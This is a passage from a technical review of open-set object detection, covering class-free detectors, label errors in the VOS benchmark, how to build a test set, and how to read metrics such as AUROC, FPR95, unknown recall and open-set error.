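| Score ratio, FCOS | 41.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 4.4 |

The simple rule did best on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet did best on birds and signs. No method was close to usable for traffic signs. However, the rule's cut-off ranged from 1.5 to 15 depending on the dataset and detector, and a developer without examples of unknown objects would struggle to choose it.

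The super-class also makes the task easier, because unknown animals look like known ones and an ordinary detector tends to box them. These results are weak evidence of how well a method would find an object that looks unlike the known classes, such as a mattress on a motorway.

A possible reply is that, for driving, an object is anything the vehicle must not hit. This definition settles many difficult cases. It excludes shadows and posters, and it includes a wheel lying in the lane but not one attached to a parked car. Other cases remain open. Kerbs, walls and lamp posts would count as objects, although most annotators would call them background, and a stone may be dangerous even though a plastic bag of the same size is harmless. A usable rule therefore needs a minimum size, an area of road and a list of exceptions.

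Such a rule helps annotators more than it helps the detector, which still learns from labelled cars and pedestrians. It can't learn from those labels that a plank is dangerous and a flat sheet of cardboard isn't. OpenImagesRoad extends OSOD-III to several super-classes found on roads, but it counts every detection outside them as false. If none of the super-classes covers mattresses, a detector is penalized for correctly boxing one.

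### Adding an anomaly score to a class-free detector

Class-free detectors find objects without naming them, so they need a further step to tell known objects from unknown ones. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) combines the two steps in one system. It gets its boxes from the object localisation network (OLN), a Faster R-CNN without class outputs. OLN predicts how well each proposal is centred on an object and how much it overlaps that object, rather than classifying the proposal as object or background.

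The anomaly score comes from VOS, which needs classes. OLN has none, so Isaac-Medina and colleagues cluster the training objects' features before each round of training and use the clusters as classes. A variant uses FFS instead of VOS to create the virtual unknowns.

The table compares the best earlier method, based on an ordinary detector, with the best class-free version. Each cell gives the average recall in percent, first for unknown objects and then for known ones, with up to 100 boxes per image.

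| Known data | Unknown objects | Ordinary detector | Class-free detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO objects | 20.6 / 59.5 | 17.8 / 61.3 |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO objects | 10.5 / 51.8 | 15.9 / 44.1 |
| Baggage X-rays (DBF6) | Firearms and their parts | 35.4 / 56.5 | 58.9 / 52.0 |
| Baggage X-rays (SIXray10) | Firearms | 0.8 / 65.4 | 35.6 / 55.1 |
| Thermal surveillance images | Vehicles | 0.0 / 52.5 | 18.2 / 17.8 |

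The class-free detector helps most where the ordinary one finds almost no unknown objects. In the thermal images, the known classes were people, bicycles and motorcycles, and the ordinary detectors found none of the unknown vehicles. On PASCAL-VOC, whose twenty classes already cover many kinds of object, the class-free detector did no better than the ordinary one.

The driving result depends on how many boxes the system may use. With 100 boxes per image, the class-free detector found 15.9% of the unknown objects, compared with 10.5% for the best earlier method. With ten boxes, it found only 6.0%, compared with 9.2%. The additional objects it finds are therefore ranked below its top ten, among many other boxes.

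### When to change the detector

The audit described earlier is a good basis for this decision. If most unknown objects receive a known-class label, a box check is the better choice because it adds no boxes and doesn't change the detector. If the detector discards most of them, a team can first try rescoring the detector's existing boxes, as NAN-SPOT does. In the audit example, this could make it possible to detect the 50 discarded objects. To find the 80 that never had a box, the team needs a detector that proposes different boxes.

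The acceptable number of false boxes also depends on how the output is used. *DualMem* (2026) reports that only 9.1% of the "unknown" boxes from PROB, one of the detectors in the COCO-Open comparison, contained a real unknown object. Most of the others were background or known objects, though some apparent errors in such counts may be real objects that nobody labelled. Ten false boxes for each correct one may be acceptable when people search recorded images for new classes, but a car that braked for every false box would be undriveable.

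DualMem filters these boxes by comparing each one with stored examples of unknown objects and of background. The developer chooses what share of the real unknown objects the filter is allowed to discard. But the filter needs labelled examples of unknown objects, and it may discard objects unlike those examples.

A team can protect accuracy on known classes by keeping its existing detector and running a class-free one beside it, but this requires a second network and a step to merge the two lists of boxes. UnSniffer, which merges the outputs of its own two branches, deletes an "unknown" box only if its IoU with a known detection exceeds 0.98. A car can therefore keep two boxes with an IoU of 0.9, one labelled "car" and the other "unknown". A lower threshold removes more of these duplicates but can also delete the box of an unknown object close to a known one, such as a dog beside its owner.

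## Building a test set and checking its labels

An AUROC or FPR95 can only be as accurate as the labels used to compute it. Many of the figures in the preceding sections come from the VOS benchmark, which labels a detection as known or unknown based on the image it comes from rather than the object in the box.

### How the VOS benchmark labels a detection

Du and colleagues took their ID images from the validation sets of PASCAL-VOC and BDD100K. They chose OOD images from MS-COCO and OpenImages whose labels include none of the known classes, and report examining these images by hand. They run the detector on both sets and keep the detections above the confidence threshold, counting every detection in an ID image as known and every detection in an OOD image as unknown.

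| What the box contains | Correct label | Label in an ID image | Label in an OOD image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car, labelled car | Known | Known | Unknown |
| A truck, labelled bus | Known | Known | Unknown |
| A camel, labelled horse | Unknown | Known | Unknown |
| A patch of background | Neither | Known | Unknown |

This is a return to image-level labels, since every box gets the label of its image. Du and colleagues had argued against judging whole images, yet their test is valid only if no image contains both known and unknown objects. A street scene with cars, which are known, and a moose, which is unknown, would have to be excluded.

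The rule does save a great deal of work. Lee and colleagues list the number of detections that their Faster R-CNN produced:

| Known data | ID images | ID detections | Unknown data | OOD images | OOD detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 4,952 | 17,155 | MS-COCO | 930 | 1,216 |
| PASCAL-VOC | 4,952 | 17,155 | OpenImages | 1,761 | 2,171 |
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 206,339 | MS-COCO | 1,880 | 2,382 |
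| BDD100K | 10,000 | 206,339 | OpenImages | 1,761 | 1,312 |

The OOD part of the test set, unlike the full 206,339 boxes, is small enough to label by hand in a few days, and a few hundred wrong labels distort the results most there. Even with perfect labels, an FPR95 of 44% measured on 1,216 detections has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, or more if errors within an image are correlated.

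### Known objects in the OOD images

Wu and colleagues audited the OpenImages part of the benchmark with a detector trained on more than 500 OpenImages classes. They ran it on 1,852 images, slightly more than the 1,761 that Du and colleagues list, and found known objects in 104 of them (5.6%). Those 104 images contained 220 known objects, which made up 12.75% of all detected objects for PASCAL-VOC and 13.77% for BDD100K. Montoya and colleagues also found known objects in the OOD images, including unlabelled people.

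The share of detections is more than twice the share of images, probably because detectors find known objects easily and miss many unknown ones. An OOD image with a fountain and six parked cars may produce six detections, all of cars. Counting only the affected images would therefore understate the problem.

Wu and colleagues express the effect as a lemma. If an OOD image contains n known objects and the detector finds each with probability q, the expected number of false errors is qn. A box counts as an error only if the OOD check also accepts it, so at the usual cut-off the number is closer to 0.95qn. For the six cars, a detector with q = 0.8 would get about 4.6 false errors and one with q = 0.5 about 2.9, so the better detector would look worse.

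The effect on FPR95 follows from the same reasoning. Let c be the share of "unknown" detections that are really known, and F the true FPR95. If the check accepts 95% of these known objects, as it does elsewhere, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + 0.95 · c

With c = 13%, a check that rejects every unknown object still has a measured FPR95 of about 12%, and a true FPR95 of 20% is measured as about 30%. The label errors also hide differences between good checks. True values of 5% and 10% are measured as 17% and 21%, so a check that makes half as many mistakes appears only slightly better.

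When Wu and colleagues removed the affected images, FPR95 fell by 9.85 points for PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 points for BDD100K. They don't say which check they used for these figures, and the PASCAL-VOC drop is surprisingly large. The best check in their comparison on PASCAL-VOC and OpenImages had an FPR95 of about 53%, and wrong labels on 12.75% of detections could have raised that by at most 7 points. Removing whole images also removes some unknown objects that the check wrongly accepted, which may account for the rest of the drop.

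These shares are estimates, because the auditing detector also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues also give a single count of 220 known objects for two different class lists, although chair is a class in PASCAL-VOC and not in BDD100K. Results from SAM3-O2D2, the check that looks for the predicted class in the same place, suggest that the share for BDD100K may be too high. Its FPR95 on BDD100K and OpenImages was 5.0%. SAM3-O2D2 should accept a real car in an OOD image, which counts as a false positive, so with 13.77% known objects its FPR95 could hardly be below 13%. However, that test used a different detector and only 400 of the OOD images, so it may have included fewer of the mislabelled objects.

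The contamination is much lower than in some older tests for image classifiers, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in more than half of the OOD images. It is still large compared with the differences between recent methods.

### Unknown objects in the ID images

Errors in the ID images affect the cut-off γ. Wu and colleagues show that the benchmark's ID images contain unknown objects such as penguins and camels. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the check gives it a low ID score, the check is right, but the benchmark counts the rejection as a false alarm. Accepting 95% of detections in the ID images then requires a lower γ than it would for known objects alone, so more unknown objects in the OOD images are accepted as known.

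A small share of wrong labels can substantially raise the measured FPR95. Suppose the ID scores of known objects average 0, those of unknown objects average −2, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off that accepts 95% of the known objects is then −1.64, and it accepts 36% of the unknown ones. If 4% of the detections in the ID images are unknown objects mislabelled as known, the cut-off falls to −1.89 and the measured FPR95 rises to 46%, although the check itself is unchanged.

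Wu and colleagues didn't measure this effect on real data because they considered it impractical to label nearly 200,000 detections. Instead, they used a pre-trained model to estimate how many unknown objects the ID images contain:

| Known data | Known objects | Unknown objects | Images with an unknown object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | 12,648 | 746 | 430 of 4,952 (8.7%) |
| BDD100K | 185,945 | 8,129 | 1,652 of 10,000 (16.5%) |

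Unknown objects make up 5.6% of the total for PASCAL-VOC and 4.2% for BDD100K. Only unknown objects that the detector draws a box around can influence γ, so their share among detections may be lower. However, the model can count only objects of classes it has learned, and a strict reading of the BDD100K class list would make every bench and litter bin unknown.

Some known objects also lower γ because they look unusual. Wu and colleagues found birds with rare shapes or colours in PASCAL-VOC that seemed less familiar to the check than most real unknown objects did. They removed such outliers and measured FPR95 again, with OpenImages as the unknown data:

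| Check | All known objects | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Energy | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.8% | 44.7% |

This comparison favours the nearest-neighbour check. Wu and colleagues identified the outliers by their distance from other known objects, so they removed many of the objects that this check was most likely to reject. Rejecting an odd-looking bird is also a real mistake, because it is still a bird. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the outliers, but the results with all known objects show how a check would perform in use.

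Their replacement test sets, the near and far sets described earlier, address only the problem of known objects appearing in OOD images. They collected candidate images from OpenImages, prompted an open-vocabulary detector with the names of the known classes, and discarded every image in which it detected a known object with a confidence of at least 0.25. A manual check of the remaining images was optional.

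Such a filter is quick, but it can make the test too easy. If the open-vocabulary detector labels a zebra as a horse, the filter discards the image, even though a test should include unknown objects that resemble known ones. A person should therefore review the discarded images as well as the remaining ones. The cleaned sets also still label whole images, so they can't show how a check handles known and unknown objects in the same image.

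### When known and unknown objects come from different datasets

Even with correct labels, the benchmark has another problem. Its known and unknown images come from different datasets, so a check could score well on BDD100K by recognising the look of a dashboard camera. That wouldn't help on the road, where the moose and the cars appear in the same picture.

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, built a test without this difference. They trained a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC but took both the known and unknown test objects from MS-COCO, which contains all twenty PASCAL-VOC classes and sixty others. The table compares this test with the usual one. Maximum logit uses the largest class logit as the ID score. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

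| Check | Known from PASCAL-VOC, unknown from MS-COCO | Both from MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.47 / 74.32 | 74.12 / 81.62 |
| Energy | 77.60 / 64.30 | 75.97 / 70.14 |
| Maximum logit | 77.66 / 63.88 | 75.96 / 69.62 |
| VOS | 87.54 / 49.11 | 74.44 / 81.70 |

VOS was clearly the best of the four in the usual test. With a single source, its FPR95 rose from 49.11% to 81.70%, about the same as for MSP. Maximum logit did better, at 69.62%. The paper's text gives 77.6% for maximum logit, but that appears to be its AUROC from the first test.

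Caldarella and colleagues conclude that taking known and unknown objects from separate datasets makes test results misleadingly good. However, their own test changes two things at once. It takes both kinds of object from the same source, and that source isn't the dataset on which the detector was trained. An unfamiliar style of photograph may make real horses look less like the horses in the training images. Both effects matter in use, and the comparison can't separate them.

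A similar experiment by Lee and colleagues gave a different result for VOS. They replaced the known detections from PASCAL-VOC with known detections from MS-COCO and kept the unknown ones. AUROC changed by only 0.1 points for VOS and 0.6 for PLUM, but SAFE's fell by 28.4 points, from 78.6% on the ordinary benchmark to close to chance.

The choice of known objects may explain part of the disagreement about VOS. Lee and colleagues used only detections that matched a labelled object of the predicted class, and objects that the detector classifies correctly also tend to be easier for an out-of-distribution check to recognize as known. The unknown objects also differed between the two studies. The evidence of reliance on the dataset is therefore fairly strong for SAFE and mixed for VOS. Still, a method that can lose 13 points of AUROC when the known images change needs a test on images from where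 it will run.

Caldarella and colleagues also tested how much labelled objects from that place help. Their method, ICONP, keeps the detector frozen and trains a small network on the detector's box features. The network learns to place known objects close together and away from unknown ones. In the single-source test, ICONP had an FPR95 of 45.37%, below the 69.62% for maximum logit, but it had the advantage of training on real unknown objects.

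They then simulated a system in use, where people mark each decision as right or wrong and the network trains on their answers. These labels take little effort because nobody has to draw a box or name a class. Over the later rounds of feedback, FPR95 fell from 40.38% to 25.00%. The unknown classes in the final test never appeared in training, so the improvement extended beyond the objects people had already marked.

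### Scoring boxes with no object in them

A developer can test directly whether a score responds to the dataset. Lee and colleagues do this with background boxes:

1. For each detection, pick a random spot in its image that is free of detections, and put a box with the same width and height there. Skip the detection if no free spot is large enough.
2. Compute the ID score of each background box.
3. Calculate the AUROC between the background boxes from ID images and those from OOD images.

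Neither group of images is supposed to contain an object, so a score that depends only on objects should have an AUROC of about 50%. A value far from 50% in either direction means the score separates the two groups by something other than objects. The table gives the distance from 50% in percentage points. All scores use the same Faster R-CNN, except VOS, which uses its retrained version.

| Check | PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
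|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Energy | 5.2 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 4.4 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| SAFE | 20.7 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| VOS | 8.9 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| PLUM | 5.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

SAFE has the largest distance in every column. For BDD100K with OpenImages, its score separates background patches almost as well as it separates detected objects, which casts doubt on its AUROC of 95.3% there. PLUM stays within 6 points of 50% in three combinations but reaches 73.5% for PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages. Its AUROC of 94.5% for real detections there probably overstates how well it recognises unknown objects.

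Subtracting one number from the other doesn't give the part due to objects, because a score may depend on the dataset when it is computed on empty background and still depend mainly on the object when there is one. The only way to find out how much is due to objects is to remove the difference between the datasets and run the test again.

A value far from 50% can also have other causes. The random boxes are chosen to avoid detections, so some will contain an unknown object that the detector missed. PLUM's features also depend on pixels outside the box, so a zebra may affect the features of a patch of grass next to it. Differences in box size are another possible cause. Of the known detections in BDD100K, 87% fall into PLUM's group of smallest boxes away from the image border, and the background boxes are given the same sizes. If the detections in the OOD images are larger, their background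 boxes will be too, and a score that depends on size will separate the two groups of background boxes even if the images don't differ in style. PLUM avoids most of this size effect because it compares boxes of similar size.

A value near 50% also doesn't prove that the test is fair. MSP has one of the lowest distances because the detector gives most background patches similarly low scores, whichever dataset they come from. An image's style could still affect MSP's scores for real objects.

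### A procedure for building a test

A team can avoid most of these problems by labelling boxes in its own images. A few hundred carefully labelled images are likely more useful than thousands with one label each.

1. **Write down what counts as known.** Include borderline cases, such as a car on a poster, a toy bus or a rider who has dismounted. Check for known classes that annotators tend to overlook. In the VOS benchmark, for example, Montoya and colleagues found dining tables where the labels mentioned only the cutlery and food on them.

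2. **Take known and unknown objects from one source.** Use the same cameras, places, seasons and times of day for both, and leave out any image that the detector saw in training. If unknown objects are so rare that the team has to search for them, it should also collect ordinary images from the same locations, or the location itself will become a clue.

3. **Choose images that contain both kinds of object.** COCO-Mixed, the test set by Liang and colleagues, has on average about three known and three unknown objects per image. In such images, a check can't succeed by recognising the scene, because the scene is the same for both.

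4. **Label every object as known, unknown or unclear.** A missing label turns a correct warning into a false alarm. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled COCO-Mixed, they added objects such as traffic cones that the first annotators had left out. They also removed images in which nobody could tell whether the labelled objects really were a cat and a bed. Marking only the unclear objects and ignoring detections on them keeps the rest of the image in the test.

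5. **Give each detection the label of the object it matches.** Use an IoU of at least 0.5, as in the audit of the detector's own errors. Detections that match no object form a separate group, neither known nor unknown. Set γ on held-out detections that match known objects, so that camels and phantom detections can't lower it. Wu and colleagues mention a shortcut that treats everything outside the labelled known objects as unknown. It saves the work of labelling unknown objects, but every known object that the annotators missed then becomes an "unknown" one.

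6. **Check a random sample of detections by hand.** Sample detections instead of images, since one street with twenty unlabelled cars can do more harm than ten images with one wrong label each. If 39 of 300 "unknown" detections turn out to be known, the error rate is about 13%, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way. If none are wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%. Check the "known" detections in the same way, ideally with two people who don't see each other's answers or the ID scores.

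7. **Search for the remaining errors where they are most likely.** Known objects with the wrong label tend to be among the "unknown" detections with the highest ID scores. Inspecting these is an efficient way to find errors, but doing so for only one of several checks would remove mostly the errors that count against that check. The team should inspect the top-scoring detections of every check it compares, then recalculate all the results with the corrected labels.

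8. **Run the background-box check.** Place the boxes away from all labelled objects, not just away from detections, and compare the boxes created for known detections with those created for unknown ones. If every image contains both kinds of object, a difference in dataset can't affect the result much, and a value far from 50% points to box size or position instead. A further safeguard is to compare known and unknown objects only within the same image. A street with eleven cars and a moose gives eleven such pairs, all with the same camera, weather and background.

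9. **Reserve some unknown classes for the final test.** If the team uses unknown objects to choose a method, adjust a cut-off or train a check, the final test should contain different classes, as in the experiments by Caldarella and colleagues. Otherwise a good result may mean only that the check has learned to recognise moose.

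## Choosing metrics and reading them

Once every unknown object has a label, some scores from the same test will look excellent while others look terrible. For example, a check can separate known from unknown boxes almost perfectly even though the detector misses most of the unknown objects. The choice of metric therefore depends on what the team needs to know.

### One hundred unknown objects

Suppose a test contains 100 labelled unknown objects and, for now, no known ones. The detector outputs 40 boxes. Thirty each cover a different unknown object and ten cover no object, so 70 objects have no box. The OOD check flags 20 of the 30 boxes on objects and 8 of the 10 empty boxes.

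Montoya and colleagues match boxes with labels at an IoU of 0.5 and sort the results into four groups. In this case they are:

- TP = 20 flagged boxes that match an unknown object;
- FP = 8 flagged boxes that match none;
- M = 10 unknown objects that keep a known-class name because the check accepted their box;
- N = 70 unknown objects without a box.

Three of the metrics follow directly:

unknown precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 20/28 ≈ 71%

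unknown recall = TP / (TP + M + N) = 20/100 = 20%

normalised open-set error = M / (TP + M + N) = 10/100 = 10%

The absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is M itself, without the division.

| Metric | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a random ID detection get a higher ID score than a random OOD detection? | Needs the individual scores |
| FPR95 | What share of OOD detections does the check accept when it accepts 95% of ID detections? | 12 of 40, or 30% |
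| Unknown precision | What share of the flagged boxes hold an unknown object? | 71% |
| Unknown recall | What share of the unknown objects does the system box and flag? | 20% |
| Unknown average precision | How good are precision and recall together, over the whole ranking of flagged boxes? | 14% to 20% |
| Absolute open-set error | How many unknown objects get a known-class name? | 10 |
| Normalised open-set error | What share of the unknown objects get a known-class name? | 10% |
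| Wilderness impact | How much do unknown objects reduce precision on the known classes? | Needs known objects |

The FPR95 in the table assumes that the team set the cut-off γ on separate ID images. It covers only the 40 boxes, and two of the 12 accepted boxes are empty. The system catches 20 of the 100 unknown objects, not the 70 that an FPR95 of 30% might suggest. If a second detector boxed ten unknown objects and nothing else, and the check flagged nine of them, FPR95 would improve to 10% but unknown recall would fall to 9%.

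AUROC has the same limitation, because it also uses only the boxes in the output. Lee and colleagues explain that if each OOD detection is ranked among the ID detections, from 0 for the lowest ID score to 1 for the highest, AUROC is 1 minus the average rank. PLUM's AUROC of 95.1% for BDD100K and MS-COCO means that, on average, an OOD detection scores below about 95% of the ID detections.

Unknown average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for the flagged boxes, ranked from most to least likely to be unknown. The usual formula replaces the precision at each point with the highest precision at that recall or higher. In the example, recall stops at 20%, so the area can't exceed 20%. The area is 20% if all 20 correct boxes rank above the eight false ones, and 0.20 × 0.71 ≈ 14% if the false ones rank first.

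A low average precision doesn't show what went wrong. As Ammar and colleagues point out, a system that boxes every unknown object but labels each as a known class scores zero, the same as a system that boxes none. The normalised open-set error is 100% for the first system and 0% for the second. Lower is better, so the system that boxes nothing gets the better value, and the error therefore needs to be reported alongside unknown recall. Subtracting the sum of the two metrics from 100% gives the share of unknown objects without a box, which is 70% in the example.

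Liang and colleagues also report an unknown F1 score, the harmonic mean of unknown precision and recall, which is 31% here. *Open World Object Detection* (2024) lists several more variants with similar names, so comparing formulas is safer than comparing names.

The false positive rate also depends on which boxes count as negatives. *Identifying Out-of-Distribution Samples in Real-Time for Safety-Critical 2D Object Detection* (Blei, Jourdan and Gählert, 2022) notes that a detector can start from tens of thousands of candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them background. If a test counted 10,000 of these candidates as negatives, the 12 wrongly accepted boxes would give a rate of 0.12% instead of 30%. The VOS benchmark avoids this by counting only detections above the confidence threshold.

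For collision avoidance on drones, Blei and colleagues propose a score that treats "unknown" as a third outcome, beside known object and background, and measures it at the fixed threshold the drone would use. One half of the score covers confusion with background:

correct flags / (correct flags + unknown objects lost as background + background flagged as unknown)

This gives 20 / (20 + 70 + 8) ≈ 0.20 for the example. The other half measures confusion with known objects in the same way. Unlike FPR95, the score falls when the detector misses unknown objects, but few other papers report this score.

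### Why open-set error and wilderness impact are hard to compare

A-OSE is a count of errors, so it grows with the size of the test set. In *Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC on images of known objects plus a growing number of MS-COCO images containing unknown objects. The A-OSE was 5,795 with 2,500 added images and 47,013 with 20,000, which is about 2.3 errors per added image in both cases.

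Dividing A-OSE by the number of unknown objects removes this dependence, provided that A-OSE counts each object at most once. Some published values count several boxes on the same object. For example, the detector CAT has an A-OSE of 4,131 on COCO-Open, which has only 1,853 unknown objects, so dividing would give an error rate of 223%.

Dhamija and colleagues introduced wilderness impact (WI), which compares precision on known classes before and after unknown objects join the test:

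WI = P_K / P_K∪U − 1

where P_K is the precision without unknown objects and P_K∪U the precision with them. If the unknown objects only add false detections, this equals

WI = A-OSE / (TP_K + FP_K)

where TP_K and FP_K are the correct and false known-class detections made without them. To apply this to the example, add 1,000 known objects, all boxed and correctly named, of which the check accepts 950. Counting the two accepted empty boxes as ordinary false detections makes 952, and WI is 10/952, or about 1%. Some papers, including that of Zhou and colleagues, multiply WI by 100.

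The mix of images affects WI as strongly as it affects A-OSE. In the experiment with added MS-COCO images, WI for the same Faster R-CNN rose from 8.9 to 32.9. Ammar and colleagues consider WI meaningless for a test without known objects, because such a test has no known-class precision to compare. Fontanel and colleagues use a version of WI that also credits objects correctly labelled unknown, and its values aren't comparable with the simpler formula's.

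Hosoya and colleagues' more basic objection is that A-OSE and WI cover only unknown objects mistaken for known ones, so a system that flags half of all cars as unknown is not directly penalized. Each metric is also computed at a single detector setting. Earlier studies usually computed A-OSE from all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05, and WI at the point where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. When Hosoya and colleagues varied the confidence threshold, the ranking of the methods changed.

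The two metrics can rank methods differently. Zhang and colleagues, who built COCO-Open, also tested on LVIS, a dataset that adds many rare classes to MS-COCO images. There, NAN-SPOT was more than five times better than CAT on A-OSE (4,640 against 25,560) but slightly worse on WI (9.36 against 8.05).

Unknown recall also depends on which predictions are counted. *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection* (2023) counts every "unknown" prediction with a score above 0.05, a threshold that may be too low for a deployed system. It also reports recall for the K highest-scoring predictions.

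### What FindMeIfYouCan found

Montoya and colleagues built the FindMeIfYouCan benchmark to measure what AUROC and FPR95 leave out. They started from the OOD images of the VOS benchmark and removed those with known objects, first by checking the labels and then by inspecting the remaining images. For PASCAL-VOC, they list 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes.

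They then divided the images by how closely the unknown objects resemble the known classes:

| Split | Known data | Images from MS-COCO | Images from OpenImages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | PASCAL-VOC | 1,174 | 908 | Zebra, bear, fox, laptop, bed |
| Far | PASCAL-VOC | 938 | 1,179 | Everything not on the list of near classes |
| Farther | BDD100K | 1,873 | 1,695 | Everyday objects, compared with street scenes |

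People chose the near classes, checked each image, and added new images to the near and far splits. The similarity of CLIP image vectors supported the order of the three groups. Some near classes are related to a known class more by setting than by appearance. For instance, the list pairs forks and carrots with "dining table", but a carrot's shape is unlikely to make a detector mistake it for a table.

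The tests covered four detectors: standard Faster R-CNN, Faster R-CNN retrained with VOS, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The OOD scores came from four families. MSP, energy and GEN (a form of entropy) use only the class outputs. Nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis and DDU (which fits a mixture of Gaussians) use the final feature vector. ViM, ASH, DICE and ReAct combine features with outputs. LaRD uses features pooled from an earlier layer. Most of the feature-based scores could not run on YOLOv8. Every test used the usual 95% cut-off.

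On average, the systems correctly identified about 14% of near unknowns. For farther unknowns, the average was about 3% with output-based and combined scores and about 9% with feature-based scores and LaRD. The table shows percentages for the ordinary Faster R-CNN with the energy score. The "no box" column is 100 minus the sum of the two columns before it.

| Unknown data | AUROC | Unknown recall | Normalised open-set error | No box | Unknown precision |
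|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, near | 86.5 | 24.8 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 75.9 |
| MS-COCO, far | 82.3 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 80.3 | 66.3 |
| MS-COCO, farther | 72.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 95.0 | 22.9 |
| OpenImages, near | 81.5 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 66.7 | 73.6 |
| OpenImages, far | 81.8 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 87.6 | 70.1 |
| OpenImages, farther | 73.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 96.0 | 22.1 |

AUROC is nearly the same for near and far unknowns, whereas unknown recall more than halves from near to far. The detector also gives near unknowns a known-class name more often, largely because it boxes more of them. Among boxed objects, the out-of-distribution check was not consistently worse on near unknowns. It flagged 61% of near and 50% of far unknowns from MS-COCO, and 46% of near and 53% of far unknowns from OpenImages.

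The drop from far to farther unknowns is harder to interpret than the difference between near and far, because the detector changes as well. The near and far results come from a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC. The farther results come from one trained on the street scenes of BDD100K, which is also less accurate on its own known classes. This detector may miss a banana on a kitchen counter because the object, the setting and the picture style are all new to it.

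The most striking gap between old and new metrics occurs with RT-DETR trained on BDD100K. On OpenImages, the Mahalanobis score had a near-perfect AUROC of 99.7% and FPR95 of 1.1%, but unknown recall was only 14.9%. The normalised open-set error rounded to zero, so almost all the other unknown objects had no box.

AUROC can improve greatly without the detector finding any more unknown objects. On the farther OpenImages images, replacing energy with LaRD on Faster R-CNN raised AUROC from 73.3% to 97.7%, but unknown recall was 3.4% with both. The detector had boxed only about 4% of the objects, so better scoring could barely raise recall.

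A method can also fail completely at the chosen cut-off despite a reasonable AUROC. GEN on an RT-DETR trained on PASCAL-VOC had an AUROC of 74.9% for near unknowns from MS-COCO, but its unknown recall was 0.0%. Precision can be just as misleading. Mahalanobis on Faster R-CNN had an unknown precision of 100% for near unknowns from OpenImages because it flagged very few boxes, and its recall was only 0.2%.

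The RT-DETR results on MS-COCO need particular caution because Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on MS-COCO, whose labels include zebras, bears and laptops. The network had learned to recognise these classes, even though they are outside the final class list. That may be why MSP reached an AUROC of 94.2% for near unknowns from MS-COCO and only 62.7% for those from OpenImages.

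AUROC and FPR95 are still informative. Across all the tests, they correlated with most of the new metrics (absolute values between 0.56 and 0.70), but not with unknown precision. They also count every OOD detection, whether or not it covers a labelled object, which is why Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of metric.

AUROC and FPR95 leave out images without detections, and retraining with VOS only slightly reduced the share of such images. In the worst OOD set of the original benchmark, it fell from 59% to 54%. Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence threshold to give the OOD check more boxes, but the result then depends partly on the threshold.

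### When unknown objects are rare

FindMeIfYouCan measures unknown precision on images without known objects, so known objects wrongly flagged as unknown can't lower the score. On a road, most false alarms come from known objects because there are so many of them.

The BDD100K results for PLUM show the size of the effect. Lee and colleagues had 206,339 ID detections and 2,382 OOD detections from MS-COCO, and PLUM's FPR95 was 24.35%. At that cut-off, the expected numbers are:

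- false alarms: 5% of 206,339 ≈ 10,300
- correct flags: 75.65% of 2,382 ≈ 1,800

Only 1,800 of about 12,100 flags are correct, or 15%. The rest are false alarms, roughly one per image across the 10,000 BDD100K images. AUROC and FPR95 don't reflect this because they are calculated from rates within the known and unknown groups separately, so they would stay the same if the test had ten times as many known objects.

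A better check can't solve the problem at this cut-off. Even if PLUM caught all 2,382 OOD detections, it would still raise 10,300 false alarms, and only 19% of its flags would be right. Accepting 99% of the known detections instead of 95% would cut the false alarms to about 2,060. At most 47% of the flags would then be right, and probably fewer, because the stricter cut-off would also miss some of the 1,800 OOD detections that PLUM now flags correctly.

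In general, if a share u of all detections are unknown, the check accepts a share F of those, and it flags a share a of the known ones, then

share of flags that are right = u(1 − F) / (u(1 − F) + (1 − u)a)

The benchmark has a u of 1.1%, which is probably higher than in ordinary driving. If one detection in 10,000 were unknown and F and a stayed the same, about one flag in 660 would be correct.

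The ratio of ID to OOD detections can even reverse a comparison. For PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO, PLUM's FPR95 is much worse, at 44.16%. But that test has only 17,155 ID detections for 1,216 OOD ones, so about 44% of the detections flagged as OOD really are OOD. A developer who compared this share between the two tests might conclude that PLUM works better on PASCAL-VOC, when the difference comes from how rare OOD detections are in each test.

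The same thing happens in the example with 100 unknown objects, where the 1,000 known objects add 50 false alarms and unknown precision falls from 71% to 26% (20/78). Reports of unknown precision should therefore include the numbers of known and unknown objects in the test. For a system in use, false alarms per image or per hour of driving are easier to interpret.

### When unknown objects have no label

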